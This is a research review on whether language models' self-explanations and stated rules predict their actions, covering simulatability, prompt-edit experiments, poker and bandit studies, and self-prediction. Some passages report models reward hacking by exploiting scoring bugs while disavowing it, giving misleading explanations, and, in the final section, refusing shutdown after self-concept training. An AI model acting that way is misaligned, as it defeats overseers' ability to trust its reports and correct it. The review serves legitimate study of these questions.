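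Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's choice on altered inputs. Measuring it is practical because the experimenter doesn't need to know the true cause of the choice, only what the model does when the input changes. Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the test for language models. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), they found that people thought the models' explanations were very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's behaviour.

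A high score can be misleading, because the reader may ignore the explanation and predict the model's choice from general knowledge. The score also depends on which altered input is used. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, and the explanation doesn't help with that.

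Mayne and colleagues therefore measure what the explanation adds. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the NSG is 0.3, or 30%. A value of 1 means the predictions became perfect, and a negative value means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

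The study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In six of its seven datasets, the model reads a short description of a person and makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group or another. For the altered input, the study used another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, instead of inventing an edit. Five predictor models made predictions for each of the resulting 7,000 pairs.

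Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. The average NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%), where a developer might most want to know how well a model's stated principles predict its choices. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91.0%, while predictions using the model's explanations reached 34.9%.

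To test how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, NSG was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the original explanations. For Claude 4.5, NSG was 30.2% with its own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Explanations from other models gave about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another competent model, given the question and the answer, could have supplied most of what readers learned from a model's explanation.

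Part of the remaining advantage may come from the private reasoning, which a model can use when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no private reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

### Misleading explanations

An explanation can also make a reader's predictions worse. The conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, as egregiously misleading. In these cases, all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the small Qwen3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict with or without an explanation.

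GPT-5.2 gave a clearer example in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle required continuing in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

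The wider data don't generally support the suspicion that models hide the influence of sensitive characteristics such as sex. When a model predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading if the altered case changed education or occupation, but not if it changed sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. They also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport anything, so the results provide little evidence about a model that does.

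### Causes found by editing prompts

The cause of a prediction from patient records is usually one of a short list of features, but in an ordinary conversation it could be almost anything in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE to find such causes by experiment. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations with a chatbot. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out an unexpected behaviour. The second model then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the rate of the behaviour. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

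In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, and "floor" rounds down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", with the same arithmetic, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies.

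Further edits showed that the error rate depended on the parameter names. Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time with "upper" and "lower", and about 10% of the time with "multiplier" and "offset". With the original names, Gemma still made the error about 73% of the time even when a comment in the code explained what the two parameters did. It usually traced the individual steps correctly and then contradicted them in its summary, and nothing in the reply indicated that the names were responsible.

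A case from Qwen3-8B is closer to the hint test, because the model gave a reason for its choice. A user asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and in its private reasoning it explained that the show had been a big hit. With the show at the end of the list instead, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30 replies.

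If fame had been the reason, moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom should have made little difference. At the bottom, it appeared in 4 of 30 replies, which is about what chance would give, since a model picking 2 of the 14 shows at random would include it in about 4.3 of them. Fame may have helped while the show was at the top, but it had no visible effect at the bottom. The show's position was part of an ordinary request rather than a planted cue, and the explanation was plausible enough that few readers would have questioned it.

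Sometimes the model's reasoning omits the choice rather than giving a false reason for it. Another user asked Qwen for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 replies, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of the 30, it planned the timeline's events in its reasoning without mentioning how it would portray him. When the system replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 replies.

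Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's activations would reveal such causes. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They scored its judgements by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three activation-reading tools.

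The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a link between them. One tool, which describes activations in plain language, stated a causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. If current tools can't find the link in the activations, models' failure to report it is less surprising, though the link may exist in a form the tools miss.

### Training models to report causes

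An experimenter can check what an explanation predicts and use the result to train the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted hints in prompts and rewarded chains of thought that let a second model predict how the first would answer without the hint. When the reasoning failed this test, they had the model rewrite it to state the hint's influence, and trained on the new version.

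Hase and Potts score the reader by the geometric mean of the share of real effects it detects and the share of non-effects it correctly dismisses. A reader that always says "no effect" scores zero on this measure, but could do well on simple accuracy because most hints don't change the answer. Training raised the score by about 35 percentage points, though the improvement did not extend to hints that argue against an option.

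It also shrank to 2 points, measured as plain accuracy, when Hase and Potts trained and tested on more general changes, such as asking the same question about different things. The two figures are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that success with planted hints is weak evidence about explanations in general. The method doesn't aim to change what the model does. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may defer to Stanford professors as much as before, as long as it admits doing so.

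Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on the results of CHIVE's experiments. Each example paired one of the model's own conversations with a proposed edit, and the model had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. The training sets had about 37,000 and 40,000 examples.

Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from a different source. They also improved on hint tests, which the training hadn't included. Before training, when the hint was a user's opinion, the smaller model always said that the hint had mattered. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the hint did matter and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model still answered yes far too rarely, and detected only 11% of the cases where a user's opinion had an effect.

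On every set of new conversations, the trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model with no training on their behaviour. The trained models also showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour in the cross-prediction test. These results suggest that the training mainly taught the models which edits tend to matter.

Answering yes or no about someone else's proposed edit is easier than naming the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behavior in full when asked, giving causes and supporting experiments. Such explanations would be far more useful because they could identify causes nobody had thought to test, but the results were weaker. On hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at citing the hint as the cause only when it was responsible rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the outside reader's 0.64. The smaller model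 learned to cite hints without learning when they mattered. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had made a difference and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

On CHIVE's ordinary conversations, explanations from before training did not help other models predict the effects of edits. Those from after training helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. A strong predictor already does well from the conversation alone, so believing such claims is more likely to make its predictions worse.

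Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results. To explain a prediction about a patient, a model has to identify which of about ten listed features mattered most, and a sensible guess will often be right. Explaining the *randomNum* error would require picking out two parameter names from a 50-line program. The trained models mentioned the correct cause more often when there was a single unambiguous trigger. But the same automated system produced both the training data and the answers for that test, and Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

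## Whether a stated belief, rule or plan governs the action

An explanation that a model writes before its answer can influence its choice even if the explanation leaves out another cause. To find out what governs an action, researchers divide the process into four stages: the model's belief about its situation, the reasoning it writes, the decision it states and the action it takes. They can check whether each stage agrees with the one before it. A stronger test is to change one stage and see whether the next changes too, since two stages may agree only because something else caused both.

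### From a stated decision to an action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined the last step of this path in a poker simulator with a language model in every seat. Poker suits this purpose because a program can estimate a hand's chance of winning by repeatedly dealing the unseen cards at random, and then compare the model's play with a fixed rule. In one version, the model was prompted to think step by step, write a line beginning with "DECISION", and then give its action in a format the simulator could read.

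The table shows how often the stated decision contradicted the action, with two ways of finding the stated decision.

| | Search of the free text | Explicit decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable | 1.4% |

The text search looked for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last match. But models usually weigh several actions when reasoning about a poker hand, and the search often returned one that the model had considered and rejected. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's replies. DeepSeek's replies contained almost nothing to search because its reasoning comes in a separate field. With this method, models would have appeared to contradict themselves in about a quarter of their decisions, but most of those contradictions were errors in the search.

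The low rates in the last column are easy to achieve because the model writes its action just after the decision line, which is still in its context, so it only has to repeat a word. They are little evidence of whether a model would follow a decision stated long before it acts, or in a separate conversation, as in the tests where self-predictions matched behaviour poorly. Wang did not alter the decision line to test whether the action would change with it. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its replies that contained the line.

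### From a stated rule to a decision

The larger gap in the poker study lies earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. Wang's rule compares two numbers. Equity is the hand's chance of winning, and pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and it costs 10 to match the bet, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so a player who calls must win one time in six to break even. In a diagnostic version of the game, the model had to write four lines: its estimate of the equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise.

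In one logged hand, Haiku put the equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which made the threshold for raising 0.217. The equity was well above that threshold, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly and then wrote "call". It explained that calling was profitable but that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify a raise. Calling was indeed profitable. With a pot of 50 chips, and ignoring later bets, it would gain 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average. But that profit was only a reason not to fold, and the rule still required a raise instead of a call.

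Over 150 hands, Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could diagnose 653 of these errors. In 37.8% of them, Haiku had misjudged the equity by more than 0.15, and another 28.8% were close to a threshold. In the remaining 33.4% (218 decisions), as in the logged hand, Haiku had reasonable inputs and a correct rule, but its decision did not follow from them.

In 99.5% of those 218 decisions, Haiku was too cautious, calling, folding or passing without betting when the rule implied a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions. This argument is incomplete, because the percentage depends on how often the rule called for a raise. Raising is the boldest action, so every departure from it is cautious. The size of the mistakes is better evidence, since the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising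 by 0.19 on average, which is too much to explain as misjudging two close numbers.

Wang then kept the rule the same but changed the prompt to tell Haiku to apply it mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently apply the rule more often than it had under the first prompt, so a lack of ability does not explain the whole gap. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still too cautious.

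The prompt supplied the rule word for word, so Haiku was not breaking a commitment of its own. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and some of the calls may have been better than raising. But a reader of Haiku's four lines would have expected a raise.

Misapplied rules were much less common in DeepSeek-Reasoner, making up 8.4% of the errors that Wang could diagnose. DeepSeek mostly went wrong at an earlier step, by misjudging the equity.

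In another comparison, Wang put a rule into the prompt without asking for written reasoning, and agreement with the reference action did not reliably improve. For Flash-Lite it was 49.3%, the lowest of four prompts. This comparison is flawed as evidence that giving a model a rule has no effect, because the rule did not match the reference. The rule was to "call or raise" whenever the equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference action in those cases was usually to raise. A model that called with an equity of 0.42 would have followed the rule and still been scored as wrong.

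In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap in a simpler game. A model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. A standard method, upper confidence bound, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the button is pressed more often. The player presses the button with the highest score, and the bonus ensures that the player still tries buttons it has rarely pressed.

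Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%). When the researchers made sure the model had tried every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the method itself. So the model could use information about familiar options, and it failed to follow its own calculation mainly when the result was an unfamiliar one.

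Haiku and Gemma each wrote down a correct procedure and then departed from it in a consistent direction, towards caution in poker and towards familiar buttons in the other game. A reader who knew about this tendency could predict the action better than one who trusted the stated procedure. But Gemma 2 is an old model, and DeepSeek's results show that the tendency does not affect all models equally.

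### When written reasoning carries the answer

Unlike these two studies, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning itself. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and added mistakes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed the method of adding mistakes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The error might be a changed number or a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They counted the error as having carried through if the model then reached a wrong answer.

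Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model's answers depended more on the written steps when the task was harder for it. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. This is probably because the question remains in the context, so a model that finds it easy can work out the answer again regardless of the edited step.

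Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the difficulty of the task, and only 0.8% to the kind of error. But in their own results, the kind of error sometimes seems to matter more. On multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, errors in words carried through at most 24.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers.

It is also hard to tell why an error did not carry through. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, in which case the text did affect what it wrote next. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions. The rate of wrong answers did not depend on this classification.

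The study describes a dilemma for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the reasoning may not affect the answer, and on hard tasks an error spreads before the monitor can step in. The claim about hard tasks seems overstated, since a monitor can often read the whole chain before anyone acts on the answer. The problem with easy tasks is a real limit, although monitoring may matter least on those tasks. All three models in the study were small, and far fewer errors spread in the one specially trained in reasoning.

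Written reasoning had a stronger effect on a model navigating a maze. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a text map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole map, reasoned and chose one of four directions.

The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different direction, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction of the decision that the reasoning came from, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt. Zaman and Srivastava had found a similar effect with reasoning influenced by a hint.

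Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a single sentence claiming that its second-favourite direction was correct. This changed the model's preferred direction every time when the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases overall.

So text can govern an action without containing any argument for it. This may also help to explain the poker results. The model nearly always repeats the action named in a decision line. When it has only a rule, it must work out the action itself, and other factors can affect the result.

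In ordinary reasoning, however, a model usually states its decision after its preference has settled. Okcu and colleagues forced an answer at many points in each chain of thought to see which option the model preferred at the time. The preference changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the chain. In 753 decisions the model also stated a choice in the text, and in all but one of them the preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The statement could still have helped to keep the choice from changing.

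### Beliefs that are available but not decisive

A model may act badly because it is wrong about its situation, or because it is right and acts otherwise. To separate the two, Okcu and colleagues needed a measure of belief that did not depend on the action. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a fact such as the model's position on the map from its activations. They also inferred from the model's past choices how much it "valued" each position. From these they calculated a belief-action gap:

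gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both values use the probabilities in the decoded belief. In an invented example, the probe gives an 80% probability that the model believes it is at position X and a 20% probability that it believes it is at Y. Going up is worth 5 from X and 0 from Y, for an expected value of 4. Going left is worth 1 from X and 4 from Y, for an expected value of 1.6. If the model goes left, the gap is 2.4.

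Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the decoded beliefs became vaguer. On positions the probe had not seen in training, its accuracy at finding the model's location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make the action more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

Part of the drop in the gap may reflect a better estimate of what the model valued. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. When the inferred values barely predict the model's choices, those choices will often look inconsistent with them.

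Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning to ask six questions about the current state of the map, such as whether a wall blocked a certain direction. They recorded 682 changes in the model's preferred direction, and at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them. The model's preference changed from a good direction to a bad one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these. They also describe three decisions in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

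Accurate beliefs were therefore not enough to produce good actions. But the study did not give the model a false belief about the map and check whether its direction changed, so it does not show how far the beliefs governed the actions. The closest test edited the model's activations near the end of its reasoning. A classifier could predict quite well from these activations how decided the model was (rank correlation 0.77), but adding a pattern associated with a particular direction produced that direction in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random pattern did. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that the information may still play a part in the choice, since they tested only a few kinds of edit.

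### Acting on an inaccurate forecast

A self-account can also be wrong and still govern a choice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes a likely case. The researchers offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining carried no gain or loss. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

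If p is the chance of success, the average profit from accepting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, dollars. A model's forecast of 80% implies an average profit of 60 cents, but if its true chance is 50%, the average profit is zero.

Every model was overconfident, and all of them remained so after repeated failures, although some became less so. Yet their decisions fitted their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated the forecasts of accepted contracts from those of declined ones, and these thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The thresholds also show how much a model dislikes losing. At its threshold p, a model with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

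p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value that the model places on each level of wealth. Take an invented model that starts with nothing and accepts only above 80%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. This model treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models in the study were averse to risk in this sense.

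Experience changed some models' decisions more than their forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 changed neither its forecasts nor its decisions much and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues attribute the contrast to risk aversion. A risk-averse model accepts a contract only when its confidence is above a high threshold, so a small drop in confidence can make it decline many more. The prompt also told models to be more careful after a failure, which could have made Sonnet decline more often regardless of its forecasts.

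The evidence falls slightly short of showing that this self-account governs the decision despite being inaccurate. The model gave its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, and both may have come from the same impression of the task. A threshold will also fit the decisions well almost automatically when a model accepts nearly every contract. The missing test is to replace a forecast of 90% with 30% before the model writes its decision and see whether it then declines.

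A model can also act on its confidence without stating it. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot report how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial. In the delegation game, a model sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's number of correct answers.

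Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they would have got wrong. Models might do this by noticing which questions look difficult, so he used partial correlations to remove the effect of such surface cues. Some models still delegated more when they would have been wrong, or when their probabilities were spread over several answers. The effect was weak, with correlations of at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and it varied between sets of questions. Ackerman could not rule out the influence of cues he had not measured.

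In his other game, Ackerman told a model that its previous answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it what it had said. To succeed, the model must do something like silently predict its own answer and then act on that prediction. Of the models tested, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies could not explain. Performance on this game did not correlate with performance on the delegation game, so Ackerman treats the two as separate skills.

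### Disavowals and apologies

What a model says conflicts most sharply with what it does when it acts in a way it describes as wrong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that cheated on programming and research tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. It reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want this and disowned such strategies when asked about them. Ignorance of what users wanted therefore cannot explain the cheating in these cases.

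The model cheated despite disavowing cheating, but this does not show that the disavowal could have no effect. A model that rejects cheating when asked about it may not be considering that principle while it works on a task. METR's observation resembles the flat denials that Blandfort and Pawar collected from models that did not follow the policy they stated. To test whether a stated policy can govern behaviour, a researcher would have to put the model's own disavowal into the context of the task and measure whether it cheats less.

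In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) showed a model its earlier words before it acted. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of a model how the last round had gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise and why. They then showed both copies the apologies and reasons and asked for the next move.

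Models differed widely in how often they cooperated after apologising. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. In the same situation, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. After both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it didn't (94%).

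Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the version without any earlier history, both players apologised in all 30 of these trials, and then both defected in all 30. A later defection contradicts an apology less directly than it would contradict "I will cooperate", because an apology is not a promise. But players also chose a reason from a fixed list, and one of the reasons, "repair trust", is closer to a plan. After Mistral had defected against a cooperative partner and given this reason, both players defected in about 49% of trials and both cooperated in about 23%. After Claude gave the same reason, both players cooperated in about 74% of trials.

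The models chose when to apologise, so these differences do not show that an apology changed the next move. Claude may have apologised when it was already inclined to cooperate. The results do show that the same stated reason can precede opposite behaviour in different models, so anyone who wants to rely on such a statement would first need a record of what that model does after making it.

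## Why predictions and choices come apart

In the apology experiment, each model could read its own words before it made its move. In most tests of self-prediction, the prediction and the choice come from separate conversations, so the model can't see one when it produces the other. Any agreement between them depends on a common disposition behind both, as Blandfort and Pawar point out. The proposed explanations for the gap differ mainly on where the connection between prediction and choice fails.

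### Prediction and choice in separate conversations

If the gap arises because models describe themselves in one conversation and choose in another, their choices should match their descriptions more closely when both occur in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models.

The researchers also switched to a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a framework from social psychology. It measures the intention to take one specific action in one specific setting, such as flipping cards carefully in this card game. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that Big Five scores barely predict what a model does, but broad traits predict particular actions only weakly in people too, with correlations rarely above .20. Intentions to take a specific action correlate with people's behaviour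 at about .47.

The four tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias in word associations. The researchers tested each model under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt (standing instructions at the top of a conversation) and the policy that the questionnaire described. They then checked whether a model's behaviour correlated with its self-reports across these conditions. The last two columns of the table show whether the model's answers were similar in the two set-ups, and whether its behaviour was.

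| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Reports in the two set-ups | Behaviour in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

In a single conversation, the first three tasks average +0.40, while the best Big Five traits reached at most +0.07 on the same tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the +0.40 as human-level, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from differences between people, while the model figures come from one model under different settings.

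The sycophancy results fit this explanation best. The models' reports stayed fairly similar when the questionnaire was moved to a separate conversation, but their behaviour in one set-up was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. For Qwen 235B, it was almost exactly reversed (a correlation of −0.96). The questionnaire therefore changed what the models did, so a report that matched their behaviour with the questionnaire would not necessarily match their behaviour without it. Kocielnik and colleagues call this context priming and observe that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it.

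This may happen because the model's description of itself guides its behaviour as long as the model can see it. But the questions also stay in the conversation, and a question that describes a policy may work as a mild instruction whatever the model answers. An experimenter could separate these two effects by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with their opposites.

The correlation for implicit bias remains after separation, but it is reversed. In conditions where a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it gave more stereotyped answers, so anyone who took the report at face value would be misled. Kocielnik and colleagues still count this as a kind of coherence, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The researchers attribute both the report and the behaviour to a common cause in training.

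That leaves honesty as the one clear case in which models' self-reports match the direction of their behavior across separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the questionnaire's design kept them from fully removing the effect of a model's general style of answering. The result also depends heavily on the model. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate. Llama's correlation rose from +0.38 within one conversation to +0.66 across separate ones, which a loss of context can't explain. Shared context doesn't guarantee agreement either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation within one conversation was −0.53.

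Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the mismatch arose because the models lacked a stable identity across conversations. They put the same character description, one of 30, into both conversations. Self-reports became steadier in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour still did not match them. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour reached only +0.09 for sycophancy and dropped to +0.38 for honesty, and no model that had lost agreement between the two regained it.

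### Answering as a character

Missing context doesn't explain why different models make such similar wrong predictions about their own choices. A second explanation is based on where those predictions come from.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text of every kind, and doing this well requires representing the people and characters in the text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training refines one such character, "the Assistant", and that a chatbot's replies are mostly what this character would say. Some of their evidence is behavior that no developer would have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When experimenters started Claude Opus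 4's private reasoning with a remark about a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of machines in stories about AI takeover.

On this view, a model asked what it would do writes what such a character would say. Blandfort and Pawar explain their results similarly. Models learn much the same picture of how an assistant behaves from text about AI assistants, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Answers drawn from this picture should stay the same when the question is repeated, look alike across models, and fit other models about as well as the one that gave them. The nine evaluations showed roughly this pattern. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play, so a model may partly be describing its predecessors.

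A gap doesn't follow from the persona selection model alone and must have some further cause. If the same character produces both the self-descriptions and the actions, the two could agree, and Marks and colleagues expect knowledge of the Assistant's traits to help predict what it does in new situations.

The model may play the Assistant character inconsistently. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who is knowledgeable. The self-description may also be just one of the character's traits. A man in a novel can call himself firm and later give way, and a model trained on many such stories could reproduce both the claim and the behavior that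 contradicts it.

Some of a model's behaviour may also come from outside the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the user would ask for help with a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before chat training, the same network chose each side about half the time across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preference therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains the model's behaviour, so even a perfect description of the Assistant might leave out part of what determines it.

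### Self-descriptions that change choices

There is good evidence that self-descriptions can change what a model does, though the explanation from character might suggest that they have no effect on behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

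Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked whether a description of what "I" refers to could have similar effects. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that identified the model with its weights, and did the same for four other identities: the running process, the model family, the goal and the preferences. The dialogues defined what would count as the same self and when that self would end, but they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements, so they never described ending as bad.

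In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to end only one of these five things. In another, the maintainer will shut the model down, delete its parameters, and hand its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Identity in training | Change in refusing to let it end | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
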